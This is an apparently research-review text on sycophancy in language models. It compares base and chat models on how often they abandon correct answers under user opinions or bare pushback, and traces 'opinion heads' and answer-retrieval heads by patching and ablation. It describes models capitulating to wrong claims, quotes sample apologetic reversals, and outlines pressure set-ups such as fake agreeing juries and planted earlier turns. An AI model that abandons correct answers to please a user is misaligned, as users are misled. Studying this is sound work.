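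Real models change in roughly this way. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made the typical lead of a model's answer over its second choice two to twenty times larger, depending on the model and dataset. In OLMo-2 the lead grew at every stage, while in Tülu-3 it grew during SFT and DPO, then stayed level. Accuracy rose much less, by a few points on most datasets and by at most 17 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The finished models gave their answers a median probability of 0.89 or more, yet were right on only 57% to 71% of the MMLU questions. Their larger leads make it harder for a user to change their answers, whether those answers are right or wrong.

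The researchers separated firmness from push by sorting each checkpoint's correct answers into fifths by firmness and comparing checkpoints at equal leads. Within a checkpoint, the push of "I think the answer is B" differed by at most a factor of two or three between the fifths, while the lead grew several-fold. Most of the variation in flip rates therefore came from firmness. The finished chat models generally flipped less than their base models, even though the push on them was no smaller.

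A larger study, *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026), reached a similar result. It tested 56 open models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on questions with one right answer and one plausible wrong one, and compared 23 base models with finished chat models of the same family and size. On questions that both models in a pair got right, false claims flipped 23.3% of the base models' answers and 16.3% of the chat models'. The chat models were firmer by a median of 10.75 logits. False claims also pushed them harder, by a median of 2.67 logits, but this offset only part of the gain in firmness.

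De Marez and colleagues also raise a problem with measuring push in logits. The chat models' leads varied about four times as much as the base models', so a chat model may produce larger numbers throughout. If training multiplied every logit in the five-question example by four, the push would rise from 2.5 to 10, but the same three answers would flip. When the researchers divided each model's results by the spread of its leads, they still found a large gain in firmness but no reliable difference in push. An increase in raw push therefore does not by itself show that training strengthened the mechanism that handles the user's opinion, because a change of scale near the output would also increase it.

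The fall in flip rates also depends on model size. The chat model was more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. In models of up to 2 billion parameters, post-training added less firmness, and the chat models were pushed harder even after the correction for scale. Results from small models may therefore have the opposite sign to those from the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that most studies of mechanisms use.

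### Base models already defer to claims in the prompt

Yao and colleagues ranked the sentences by how much each one influenced a checkpoint. They then chose ten comparisons between sentences, such as whether a professor's claim had more influence than that of a stranger who is almost always wrong. Across five pairs of base and finished models and four datasets, this made 200 comparisons, and the finished model kept its base model's order in 196 of them.

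Expertise alone doesn't explain the shared ranking. A user who insisted on an answer moved the models more than a professor who insisted, and a professor who "said" the answer moved them more than one who "insisted". Post-training is unlikely to have produced the same odd preferences independently, so the agreement is good evidence that finished models inherit much of their deference from pretraining.

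But the figure of 196 overstates how alike the models are. Few would expect a reversal in five of the ten comparisons, since three set an endorsement against a sentence that only mentions an option and two set confident wording against hedged wording. The Llama-3.1 base model also counts twice, once against Meta's chat model and once against Tülu-3. The test compares only the order of the sentences, not the distances between them.

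In the base models, the strongest and weakest sentences differed by only a logit or two. Post-training widened this range several-fold in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it about the same in the models descended from Llama-3.1. The widening looks like amplification, though a larger output scale could account for at least part of it.

Some of the effect apparently comes from the model seeing a letter in the prompt, whether or not a source endorses it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" attributes no opinion to anyone, yet it made B more likely and had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. In the base models, the professor's claim or the user's opinion added only about one logit to the effect of mentioning the letter. An attention head that copies letters from the prompt could therefore produce much of what looks like deference without representing anyone's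 opinion.

Post-training did add one distinction that the base models lacked. Base models of every size tested treated a claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" much like a bare mention of the option. After post-training, every family gave such a claim less weight than a bare mention. The reduction was usually small, but in Qwen2.5 chat models of 14 to 72 billion parameters it reached about four logits under the chat template. This may reflect a new computation, though a component that newly responds to an old signal of unreliability would have the same effect. In either case, the change makes the model harder to mislead, so it can't explain why chat models give in.

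Other preferences among sources came with scale rather than post-training. In the Llama-3.1 base models, the user's advantage over the professor shrank from 0.75 logits at 8 billion parameters to 0.13 at 70 billion. As the Qwen2.5 base models grew, a half-logit advantage for the user became a half-logit advantage for the professor. Chat models shifted in the same direction, which again suggests that they acquired these preferences in pretraining.

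### Capitulation is much more common after post-training

In the second-turn test, the user met a correct answer with bare pushback. Without the excluded OLMo-2 base model, three base models remained.

On MMLU, those three base models mostly kept their answers. They abandoned no more than 20% at any level of firmness, except that Qwen2.5 had a higher rate on the two-fifths of its answers that were least firm. For the firmest fifth, the rate was close to zero. The finished chat models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abandoned nearly all of them. They still abandoned between 6% and 52% of their firmest answers, and only Mistral's chat model had a rate as low as those of the base models.

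Six of the nine post-trained checkpoints have a measurable base model, and all six gave in more often than that base model at equal firmness. The other three, all versions of OLMo-2, have no base model to compare with. Yao and colleagues report that the base models, though generally steady, were less so on the dataset taken from Sharma and colleagues, where the questions have two options. A model that doubts its first answer then has only one other answer to choose, so a bare objection effectively names the alternative.

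Yao and colleagues conclude that capitulation can't be an amplification of something the base models do, but the base models' low rates of capitulation alone don't establish this. A mechanism that takes one logit off the correct answer's lead in the base model might flip almost no answers, while the same mechanism at five times the strength flips half of them. They could not compute a push here, because a bare objection names no rival option against which to measure that lead. They report only how often the correct answer lost, so the base models may still have a weaker version of the mechanism.

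The base models may also have kept their answers for reasons unrelated to confidence. Text predictors tend to repeat earlier text, which by the second turn includes the model's first answer. A bare objection doesn't introduce another answer letter, so repetition alone would preserve the original answer. If so, some of the increase in capitulation would come from post-training weakening or overriding this tendency, rather than from a new response to disagreement.

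The results for a named alternative are compatible with this explanation. When the user's second message was "I think the answer is B", the Llama-3.1 base model switched to the suggested option on about half the questions, however firmly it had held its first answer. It may have copied each of the two letters in the conversation about equally often. But the Mistral base model never switched when its first answer was firmest, so repetition can't explain all the base models' results in the same way.

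The post-trained models gave in far more often when the user named an alternative after they had answered. The same sentence flipped between 12% and 52% of their correct answers when it came before the answer, and between 61% and 100% when it came as a reply. All three OLMo-2 versions gave up all of their firmest answers, the Llama-3.1 and Mistral chat models gave up nearly all of theirs, and the Tülu-3 checkpoints gave up between a third and three-quarters.

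Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the exception. It abandoned almost all of its least confident answers but only about a quarter of its most confident ones, and on those it gave in to the user less than its base model did. Post-training can therefore produce a chat model whose initial confidence in an answer still affects how it responds to disagreement.

Yao and colleagues call the behaviour of the other models compliance, because a model weighing evidence would give up loose answers more readily than firm ones. But a capitulation rate near 100% at every level of firmness is ambiguous, since a push larger than the model's largest lead would also produce it. The flat rate of about 50% in the Llama-3.1 base model is harder to explain this way, and it appeared before any post-training. They also conclude that capitulation is unrelated to firmness. This fits most of the results for named alternatives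 but not those for bare pushback, where every post-trained model gave up its loose answers more often.

### SFT can introduce capitulation before any preference optimisation

Tülu-3 is the only lineage in the study in which capitulation was measured before SFT, after SFT and after DPO. The Llama-3.1 base model rarely gave in. The SFT checkpoint abandoned the most answers under bare pushback at every level of firmness, and DPO then reduced the rate. SFT therefore accounts for the whole increase in this lineage, and preference optimisation can't have introduced the behaviour.

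In OLMo-2, capitulation under the same objection rose from SFT to DPO and again in the final version. Both projects followed the same sequence of stages, so a stage's name doesn't predict its effect. The rise at the last stage is hard to attribute to human approval, since the rewards there were verifiable. Because there is no test result for the OLMo-2 base model, it isn't clear how much capitulation SFT had already added.

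The lineages also differ in how much a professor's claim influences them. After SFT, such a claim had almost the same effect on Tülu-3 as a bare mention of the option, and the later stages partly restored its influence. The SFT checkpoint also abandoned its answers most readily when a user objected, and a single tendency to please would not easily produce both results.

Blank and colleagues report that capitulation rises at the DPO stage in OLMo-3, a pattern more like OLMo-2's than Tülu-3's. Preference optimisation can thus add a good deal to capitulation, but the behaviour can appear without it.

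### Earlier disputes about base models

The disagreement over where sycophancy comes from began with tests on matters of opinion rather than fact. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user and asked whether they agreed with a statement on which people differ, such as that most recent research on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track. Larger models sided with the user more often, even before any RLHF.

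Among the largest models in the study by Perez and colleagues, the one without RLHF agreed with users less than the RLHF versions did, but those versions showed no consistent trend with further training. In the 22-billion-parameter models, more RLHF if anything reduced agreement. Many readers nevertheless took the study's graph as evidence that RLHF causes sycophancy. The model without RLHF may not have been a pure base model either. Anthropic's training recipe at the time could begin RLHF from a model already tuned to behave as if its prompt contained fourteen example conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. If Perez and colleagues started from such a model, their result doesn't describe pretraining alone.

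nostalgebraist (2023), in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*, found the original result surprising. A base model predicts what each speaker will say next, and nothing in the prompt indicated that this particular assistant would share the user's views. On the same questions about language research, OpenAI's large base model davinci agreed with the user 49% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. An early SFT version agreed 53% of the time. The rate reached 95% in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned without reinforcement learning, and 93% in text-davinci-003, which it had tuned with it. In these models too, strong agreement preceded reinforcement learning, although human ratings may have influenced which examples OpenAI used for tuning.

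According to the summary by Yao and colleagues, Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that Google's PaLM base models were sycophantic, and that the sycophancy increased with scale and increased further with instruction tuning. So early studies of base models from different companies got different results even when the user stated a claim before the model answered. None of them measured what happens when a user objects to an answer the model has already given.

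### Low counts and unfamiliar prompts

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide recent evidence that base models rarely give in. Their paper, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, is a companion to the circuit study by Gupta, Zhang and Jin. They tested seven misleading cues, including a stated opinion, an irrelevant argument, examples with wrong labels and a fabricated earlier answer from the assistant. They left out the dataset's "Are You Sure" dialogues, so their results cover deference and related biases but not bare pushback.

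Four of the five base models produced between 0.2% and 3.9% as many flips as their chat versions. These percentages compare counts, though, and the base models had far fewer correct answers that could flip. The table converts the published counts into rates by dividing the number of answers that moved to the suggested option by the sum of that number and the number that stayed correct.

| Model | Base, all cues | Chat, all cues | Base, stated opinion | Chat, stated opinion |
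|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 3,173 (0.3%) | 5,953 of 12,686 (47%) | 2 of 412 (0.5%) | 896 of 2,648 (34%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 of 3,987 (1.6%) | 5,222 of 16,458 (32%) | 12 of 660 (1.8%) | 425 of 2,998 (14%) |
| Mistral-7B | 95 of 1,437 (6.6%) | 5,626 of 11,290 (50%) | 19 of 225 (8.4%) | 811 of 2,217 (37%) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 of 3,707 (7.6%) | 7,146 of 11,046 (65%) | 46 of 638 (7.2%) | 918 of 2,117 (43%) |
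| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 of 10,248 (54%) | 3,677 of 15,583 (24%) | 457 of 1,801 (25%) | 378 of 2,858 (13%) |

The difference between the Mistral base and chat models is smaller in flip rates than in flip counts. The base model had 1.7% as many flips as the chat model, but its flip rate was about 13% of the chat model's. Gupta and colleagues also report rates by stage for OLMo-2, and the largest rise is during SFT, from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7%. Their 5.3% is lower than the 7.6% in the table, probably because they divide by all the questions that the model first got right, including those where it moved to a third option. If so, the base model changed to an answer that nobody had suggested on about 30% of these questions, so many of its answers were unstable for reasons other than deference.

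Yao and colleagues understate how sharply these results contradict their own. They suggest that Gupta and colleagues found an effect of post-training because Gupta's team counted flips instead of measuring push. But in Yao's own single-turn test, base models usually flipped more often than finished models, and De Marez and colleagues found the same on average. The difference between flips and push therefore can't explain why Gupta and colleagues found far fewer flips in base models.

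The prompt format is a better candidate. Gupta and colleagues gave each base model the same prompts as its chat version, and the base models answered few questions correctly, which suggests they struggled with the conversational format. Yao and colleagues also tested base models inside a chat template and found that the template made little difference, but they began the assistant's reply with "Answer:". That cue may have been enough to make an unfamiliar conversation resemble an ordinary quiz.

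This would also fit the context switch in the circuit study, where brief training on ordinary assistant examples made a base model follow misleading cues in chat format. On this reading, much of the jump from 5.3% to 57.7% in OLMo-2 occurs because SFT teaches the model to answer in a conversation, which exposes an existing tendency to follow cues. No one has tested this directly by giving the OLMo-2 base and SFT checkpoints the same questions with and without "Answer:" already in place.

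Qwen2.5 reverses the usual pattern, as its base model gave in more than twice as often as its chat version. Gupta and colleagues point out that its developers used earlier Qwen chat models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. This data could have taught the base model both the format of a conversation and an assistant's habit of agreeing, so part of its behaviour might come from the post-training of those earlier models.

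As this explanation would predict, the Qwen2.5 base model also abandoned loosely held answers under bare pushback more often than the other two base models in Yao and colleagues' test. But it also handled Gupta and colleagues' conversational prompts best of the base models, and familiarity with the format could have made it abandon answers more often without any learned habit of agreeing. Separating these possibilities would require pretraining two otherwise identical models, one with assistant-written text and one without.

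### Conflicting results on bare pushback

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) report the apparent counterexample for capitulation in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, challenged each answer without offering an alternative, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama abandoned 51.7%. On MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, the rates were between 52% and 64%. Yao and colleagues cite these as results for base models, which would conflict with their own results.

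The results labelled "Base" in Genadi and colleagues' tables are probably for chat models. They use the label for a model whose activations they didn't alter, and they never say that they used pretrained checkpoints. Their sample replies include "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies" and are formatted like a chat model's. Capitulation rates of about half are unremarkable for small chat models, so the study gives no good reason to doubt that base models capitulate less than chat models.

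Capitulation rates need to be read alongside the rate at which a model corrects wrong answers under the same challenge. When challenged, Gemma-3-4B changed 21% of all its answers from right to wrong and 11% from wrong to right, so it lost about two-fifths of its correct answers and corrected about a quarter of its wrong ones. The challenge made the model less accurate overall, but its willingness to reconsider was sometimes useful.

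Published summaries of a 2025 study of repeated pushback by Hong and colleagues also conflict. Yao and colleagues cite it as showing that alignment tuning increases sycophancy over several turns, while De Marez and colleagues cite it as finding no clear effect of post-training. The study can't settle whether base models capitulate until someone resolves that difference.

Yao and colleagues' own result is uncertain mainly because they ran the second-turn test only inside chat templates. Counting only lettered replies guards against simple failures to answer, but a base model can give a letter after "Answer:" without treating the preceding objection as addressed to it. Yao and colleagues also tried a plain-text dialogue with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels on the OLMo-2 base model, but only for claims made before the answer. Casting the model as an assistant with these labels reversed the order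 of the user and the professor, changing whom it deferred to most. Running the bare objection in the same format would show whether base models keep their answers in a conversation they can follow.

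## Attention heads that carry a stated opinion, before and after post-training

Behavioural tests suggest that base models already defer to claims in the prompt, but don't show whether they use the same components as chat models. Chen and colleagues identified components responsible for deference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then looked for them in its base model.

They began with 2,476 MMLU questions in science, medicine and engineering, leaving out subjects such as mathematics that need multi-step calculation. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly and still did when they swapped the letter or the text of the correct option with that of each wrong one. This removed questions where the model only remembered a letter. On 32.8% of the remaining questions, at least one of the three possible wrong opinions changed the model's answer. The later experiments use only these questions,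 each with the opinion that moved the model most, so the results describe how the model gives in when it does, rather than how it responds to a typical opinion.

### The opinion arrives before the answer

The researchers compared the plain, deceptive and label-swapped runs of the helium example. The model's output changes from D to B in both altered runs. The change comes from the user in the deceptive run, whereas in the label-swapped run it happens because B is now the letter for helium.

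Chen and colleagues first applied the logit lens. Up to layer 16, the four letters had roughly equal probabilities. From layer 17, the probability rose sharply for the correct letter in the plain run and for the user's letter in the deceptive run. On this evidence alone, the opinion might seem to have no effect until the model is choosing its answer.

Patching gave a different result. The researchers took the residual stream at the final position of the plain run and inserted it into each of the other runs, one layer at a time. In the label-swapped run, this had almost no effect before layer 17, where it abruptly restored the original letter. In the deceptive run, the correct answer began to recover at around layer 12. Information about the opinion had therefore reached the final position about five layers before any answer appeared there, in a form that the output matrix can't convert into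 an answer.

The last layer before answer retrieval is 16 in Llama, 17 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 27 in Gemma-2-9B-it for any cut-off between about 0.05 and 0.13 on the recovery score.

### Opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads

The researchers then patched one attention head at a time. Before layer 17, some heads restored the correct answer in the deceptive run but had little effect in the label-swapped run. The correlation between a head's effects in the two runs was 0.26. From layer 17 onwards it was 0.85, because the same heads mattered whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. Chen and colleagues call the strongest heads in the first group "opinion heads" and those in the second "answer-retrieval heads".

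Probes supported the distinction. In the deceptive run, a probe could decode the user's wrong answer from the output of the opinion heads much better than the correct answer. In the plain run, it could decode neither answer clearly. The answer-retrieval heads encoded the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the deceptive run, as expected if they write out whichever answer the model has reached.

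When the researchers replaced the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads with their values from the plain run, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 100% to 13.5%. Doing the same to more heads changed little. The share started at 100% because the set contained only questions on which the model had given in.

Patching needs a matching prompt without the opinion, which is not available in ordinary use, so the researchers also tried ablation, setting each head's output to zero. Removing a single opinion head raised accuracy in the deceptive run by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy in the plain run by at most 6. Removing a few heads together eliminated most of the sycophantic answers with little further loss of accuracy.

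Removing these heads may do more damage than these figures suggest. Plain accuracy covers only questions the model had answered correctly through every swap, so it can't reveal damage to weaker knowledge or other abilities. The researchers also removed heads in order of how well removing each one alone had worked, which favours a good result from the first few.

The opinion signal is spread across more heads in Mistral and Gemma than in Llama. Patching the ten strongest heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma, and patching twenty reduced it to 13.1% in Gemma. Removing one head raised accuracy in the deceptive run by at most 16 points in Mistral and 18 in Gemma. The division between early and late heads appears in all three models, but Llama may be the only one in which a few heads are decisive.

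### What the opinion heads respond to

The user's sentence and the model's reply both contain "I believe the answer is (", so a head that just copies repeated text could produce the same results. Chen and colleagues tested this possibility in several ways.

They first repeated the patching on TriviaQA, whose questions have no lettered options. The effects of the early heads correlated at 0.85 with those on MMLU, and eight of the ten strongest heads were the same. In another test, the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". The correlation was 0.86, and eight of the top ten heads were again the same.

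The researchers also looked for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They scored every head on both parts of this behaviour, using repeated random sequences. Seven heads in Llama were in the top 5% on both scores, and none of them was among the ten strongest opinion heads.

The output of opinion heads also seems to identify the user's answer without containing it. The researchers took a head's output from one trivia question and inserted it into the run for an unrelated question. If the output contained the answer, the first question's wrong answer should have become more likely in the second run. Output from answer-retrieval heads made it much more likely, while output from opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. Most of the opinion signal is therefore usable only within its own prompt, where the answer-retrieval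 heads can use it to find the user's answer.

A further test links deference to one form of capitulation. The model first answered correctly, and the user then rejected the answer and proposed another. Eight of the ten strongest heads again matched, with a correlation of 0.73. This evidence is a little weaker, because the second-turn prompt adds a whole exchange, including the model's own answer, and the patch removes the effects of all of it. Pushback without a proposed answer involved a largely different set of heads.

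### Late override and rerouted attention

An earlier study, *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), reached a different conclusion about where sycophancy begins, mainly because it relied on the logit lens. It tested seven models on MMLU questions with a wrong opinion attached, and the models agreed with the opinion on 63.7% of questions on average. That figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so it doesn't measure how often they abandoned correct answers.

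In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores for the correct answer and the user's answer separated between layers 16 and 19, with the user's answer clearly ahead at about layer 19. Wang and colleagues describe this as learned knowledge being overridden in late layers. But they also observe that the model never develops a strong preference for the correct answer when the prompt contains an opinion. A possible reason, based on the results of Chen and colleagues, is that the opinion is already at the final position when retrieval begins.

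The causal test by Wang and colleagues can't distinguish between the two accounts. They patched Llama at the last of its 32 layers, where their measure of divergence between the runs was highest. This reduced agreement with the user by 36 points, but the model has done nearly all its computation by then, so the result is weak evidence about where the opinion entered.

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) examined the answer-retrieval stage in more detail. They gave four chat models multiple-choice questions with a logical, emotional or credibility-based argument for a wrong answer placed just before the options, then replaced each head's output with its output from a neutral prompt. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the predecessor of the model above, patching one head in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 points on average, compared with 12 for the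 next best head.

This head mostly copies the option it attends to. When the researchers restored only its attention weights, without changing the content at each position, they still recovered 42 points. The persuasive text had therefore worked mainly by changing which option the head attended to. They traced this change to a single direction in the activations at the options' tokens. Raising an option's value along this direction made the head attend to that option and the model choose it. Heads several layers earlier attended to keywords in the argument and altered this value.

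Chen and colleagues equate the copying heads with their own answer-retrieval heads, and the layers match. But the earlier stages differ, because the opinion heads write to the final position, while the earlier heads found by Sun and colleagues write to the positions of the options.

The order of the prompt may explain part of this difference. In these models, a token can only use information from earlier tokens. Sun and colleagues put their argument before the options, so it could affect how the model represented them. A claim placed after the options can't do this and has to influence the answer some other way. A model may thus have several routes from a claim to an answer, and a list of heads found with one prompt layout may be incomplete for another.

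In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël traces the behaviour to an MLP weight matrix instead. In ten of eleven open models, compressing the matrix's strongest direction reduced sycophancy and amplifying it increased sycophancy. Sun and colleagues found that MLPs mattered much less than a few attention heads. Both findings can be right because the interventions differ. Sun and colleagues' patching isolates what the persuasive text changed, while Noël's edit to a weight matrix affects every prompt and could, for example, change how firmly the model holds its answers. A matrix can therefore control how often a model gives in without carrying the user's opinion.

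### The same heads in the base model

To find out when the heads acquired their roles, Chen and colleagues repeated the head-by-head patching on the Llama-3.1-8B base model.

The base model has no chat template, so the researchers gave it the question and options as plain text. They also replaced the opinion with a bare assertion, "The answer is (B)." They thought "I believe" would be ambiguous, since a base model has not learned that "I" in such a prompt means the user. The prompt ended with "The answer is (". The chat model received the same wording inside its usual template. The comparison used only questions that passed the screens in both models.

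| Measure | Early heads | Late heads |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-run outputs inserted into | Deceptive run | Label-swapped run |
| Heads among the ten strongest in both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between base and chat effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of chat effects against base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, base | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, chat | 0.116 | 0.118 |

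The overlap is far greater than chance would produce. Two random selections of ten from the 544 heads in layers 0 to 16 would share 0.2 heads on average. Post-training therefore did not build this set of early heads from scratch. The late heads hardly changed, which supports the researchers' conclusion that post-training left answer retrieval essentially as it was.

They also conclude that post-training amplified the heads that carry the opinion. The evidence for this is weaker, and the size of the increase depends on how one measures it.

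### How much the opinion heads changed

The average of 0.116 comes from the ten early heads with the largest effects in the chat model. Heads chosen for high scores in one model will tend to score lower in another, even if training has made no general difference. Suppose that the early heads' effects averaged about zero in both models, had the same spread and correlated at 0.68. Ten heads averaging 0.116 in the chat model would then be expected to average

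$$0.68 \times 0.116 \approx 0.079$$

in the base model. Selection alone could therefore make the chat model's heads look about one and a half times as strong. The reported ratio is 2.3, so selection may account for a good part of the increase but probably not all of it.

The slope of 1.33 uses all the early heads, which avoids this problem, but it has the opposite bias. Noise in the base model's scores flattens the line. Dividing the slope by the correlation gives a measure that treats the two models alike, assuming an ordinary least-squares fit:

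$$\frac{\text{spread of effects in the chat model}}{\text{spread of effects in the base model}} = \frac{1.33}{0.68} \approx 2.0.$$

The same calculation gives about 1.05 for the late heads. The early heads' effects are thus roughly twice as spread out in the chat model, and this doesn't depend on choosing the strongest heads. But noisier measurements in the chat model could also widen the spread.

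A second difficulty is that the score measures the share of the opinion's total effect that a patch undoes, not the size of the effect in logits. Suppose a claim reduces the correct answer's lead by 4 logits in the base model and 2 in the chat model, and one head accounts for 0.2 logits of the reduction in each model. The head's score doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 although its effect is unchanged. Yao and colleagues found that a claim's effect was generally no smaller after post-training, so a shrinking total is not the most likely explanation for a higher score. But training could also have weakened other routes from the claim to the answer, leaving these heads with a larger share.

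The two models' prompts also differed in format, so some of the increase may come from the chat template, which could make the opinion heads more active without any change in how they handle plain text. Running the chat model on the base model's prompts would separate the effect of the template from that of the weights.

The choice of wording matters even more for interpreting what the shared heads do. In the base model's prompt, "The answer is (B)." appears shortly before "The answer is (", so any good text predictor would tend to continue with B. The evidence that opinion heads follow descriptions and are not induction heads comes from the chat model. Before post-training, the same heads might respond to any asserted answer, or even to a repeated phrase, and only afterward come to represent a user's view. If so, post-training would have broadened their role as well as increased their effect.

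A test with a real opinion seems feasible. Wang and colleagues found that "I believe" produced more agreement than "They believe" in all seven of their models, by 13.6 points on average. Three of the seven (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) are base models, so base models can evidently respond to grammatical person, even if they don't connect "I" with a user as a chat model does.

Even if the increase is real, it may not come from changes in the opinion heads' own weights, because patching each head also measures how later parts of the network process its output. The weight transplants by Gupta, Zhang and Jin also leave open the possibility of a change elsewhere in the network, though they may have studied different heads.

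### A similar weakness in base models from four families

The comparison of individual heads covers only one pair of models. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) provides broader evidence about base models, but it uses a different kind of pressure and measures less inside the models.

The researchers' main subject is again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It answered 400 MMLU humanities questions after reading replies from three other chat models, all arguing for the same wrong answer, and a closing line stating that all three agreed. The researchers define yield as the rate at which this pressure succeeds. For Llama, they calculated it from the activations at layer 25, counting a question as a success when the activations were closer to the average for the wrong answer than to the average for the correct one. The yield was 76% when the replies were in the user's message and 98% when they appeared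 as the assistant's own earlier turns. With a single insistent user, it was 44%.

To locate the effect, Kumarappan and Mujoo patched in activations from a run on the question alone. Patches at layers 10 to 12 did nothing, recovery began at layer 14, and from layer 18 onwards a patch restored about 97% of the lost probability of the correct answer. Within this window, the effect came through attention outputs, and they detected no contribution from the MLPs. They found nearly the same window in Mistral's chat model. The window starts somewhat later than the layer where the opinion first had an effect in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and it overlaps with the start of answer retrieval.

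They then compared base and chat models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families in twelve comparisons, three versions of the jury for each family, using questions that both models in a pair had answered confidently. In ten comparisons, the base model yielded at least as often as the chat model. The two exceptions were both in Mistral, where the base model still yielded on 58% and 96% of questions. In the version with replies in the assistant's turns, Qwen yielded on 92% of questions before post-training and 38% after.

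Many base models tend to adopt a wrong answer when a user asserts it, and post-training often reduces this tendency. Kumarappan and Mujoo credit the reduction to RLHF, but their chat models had also gone through SFT, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Their results agree with those of Yao and colleagues, whose base models usually switched answers more often than the post-trained ones. Both studies wrote the start of the model's reply, for which Kumarappan and Mujoo used "The correct answer is (". This fits the suggestion that such an opening lets a base model continue an unfamiliar conversation as if it were a quiz.

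The paper's claim that the mechanism comes from pretraining has less support. The patching results are for chat models. For the base models, the internal evidence comes from the logit lens. It first shows the wrong answer ahead at the same layer in Gemma's base and chat models, and at layers no more than two apart in Llama's and Mistral's. Different heads could put the wrong answer ahead at the same layer, and the logit lens can't detect the earlier stage in which the opinion heads act.

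Copying could also explain much of the base models' behaviour, since the jury names the wrong letter several times. When the researchers removed the jury from the chat model's prompt and left only "The correct answer is X", the yield was 64%, compared with 44% for an insistent user. A bare assertion is therefore not simply a milder form of a user's opinion. This adds to the doubt about the base-model comparison by Chen and colleagues, which used almost the same sentence.

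Kumarappan and Mujoo also argue that pressure suppresses the model's normal reasoning and doesn't activate "a new sycophancy circuit". They decomposed the chat model's activations at layer 19 into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network similar to a crosscoder but trained on one model. Resetting the features that had become weaker under pressure lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 15.6 points, while resetting those that had become stronger lowered it by only 2.3. By "new" they mean switched on by the jury's replies in a finished model, so the result doesn't directly show what training added. It is also compatible with opinion heads, because a signal from earlier heads could be suppressing the later features.

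The four studies that trace the process through the layers differ in how much they can show about its origin:

| Study | Causal tests inside chat models | Tests on base models |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Layers and single heads in Llama, Mistral and Gemma | Single heads in Llama |
| Wang and colleagues | One late layer each in Llama and Qwen | Behaviour of OPT, Falcon and Pythia, without matching chat models |
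| Sun and colleagues | Heads and attention weights in Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen | None |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Layers, attention and MLPs in Llama and Mistral | Behaviour in four families, logit-lens timing in Llama, Mistral and Gemma |

None of these studies compares an SFT checkpoint with the preference-optimised model trained from it, so the larger effect of the early heads could have come from either SFT or preference optimisation. Tülu-3 uses the same Llama-3.1 base model and has both SFT and DPO checkpoints. Patching the seven shared early heads in each checkpoint, with identical prompts and effects measured in logits, would show whether preference optimisation increased their effect or whether it was already as large after SFT.

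## Attention heads involved when the user only objects

Opinion heads carry the answer that the user favours. If the user says only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", these heads have no such answer to carry, so a model that gives in must use other means. Base models seldom give in to these objections, so post-training is most likely to have added new internal structure for this form of capitulation.

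### Lowering an answer when the user names no other

Suppose the other two options in the helium question are neon and lithium, and the model's logits are 6 for helium, 4 for neon, 3 for hydrogen and 1 for lithium. If the user names hydrogen, adding 4 to its logit is enough to change the answer, whatever the model said before. If the user objects without naming an alternative, helium's logit has to fall relative to the others. Subtracting 3 from it would put neon, the runner-up, in front.

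The model therefore has to find the answer it gave, connect the objection to it and make that answer less likely, but it needs no separate mechanism for choosing a replacement. It might lower the probability of helium directly, or it might make the answer-retrieval heads attend less to the helium option, which would have much the same effect. In either case, the new answer should usually be the one that ranked second before the objection.

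A general loss of confidence would not change the answer of a model that always gives its most probable one. Halving all four logits brings the probabilities closer together but leaves helium the most probable.

### Mostly different heads in Llama

Chen and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of objection depend on the same heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In both, the model first answered correctly and the user replied "I don't think that's right," then either added "I believe the answer is (B)" or asked "Are you sure?" For each head, the researchers took the output from just before the model's first answer, inserted it just before the second answer, and measured how much this restored the original answer.

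The effects of the early heads correlated at only 0.27 between the two conversations, and four of the ten strongest heads were the same. An opinion stated before the model's answer and one stated after it had shared eight of their ten strongest heads. An overlap of four is still far more than the 0.2 expected by chance, so the two kinds of objection probably share some of the same mechanism.

Some heads had opposite effects in the two conditions. When the user only objected, restoring these heads' first-turn output helped the original answer, so their second-turn output must have been working against it. When the user named an alternative, the same change hurt the original answer, so their second-turn output had been supporting it. The pushback heads are the ones that promote a changed answer only when the user names no alternative.

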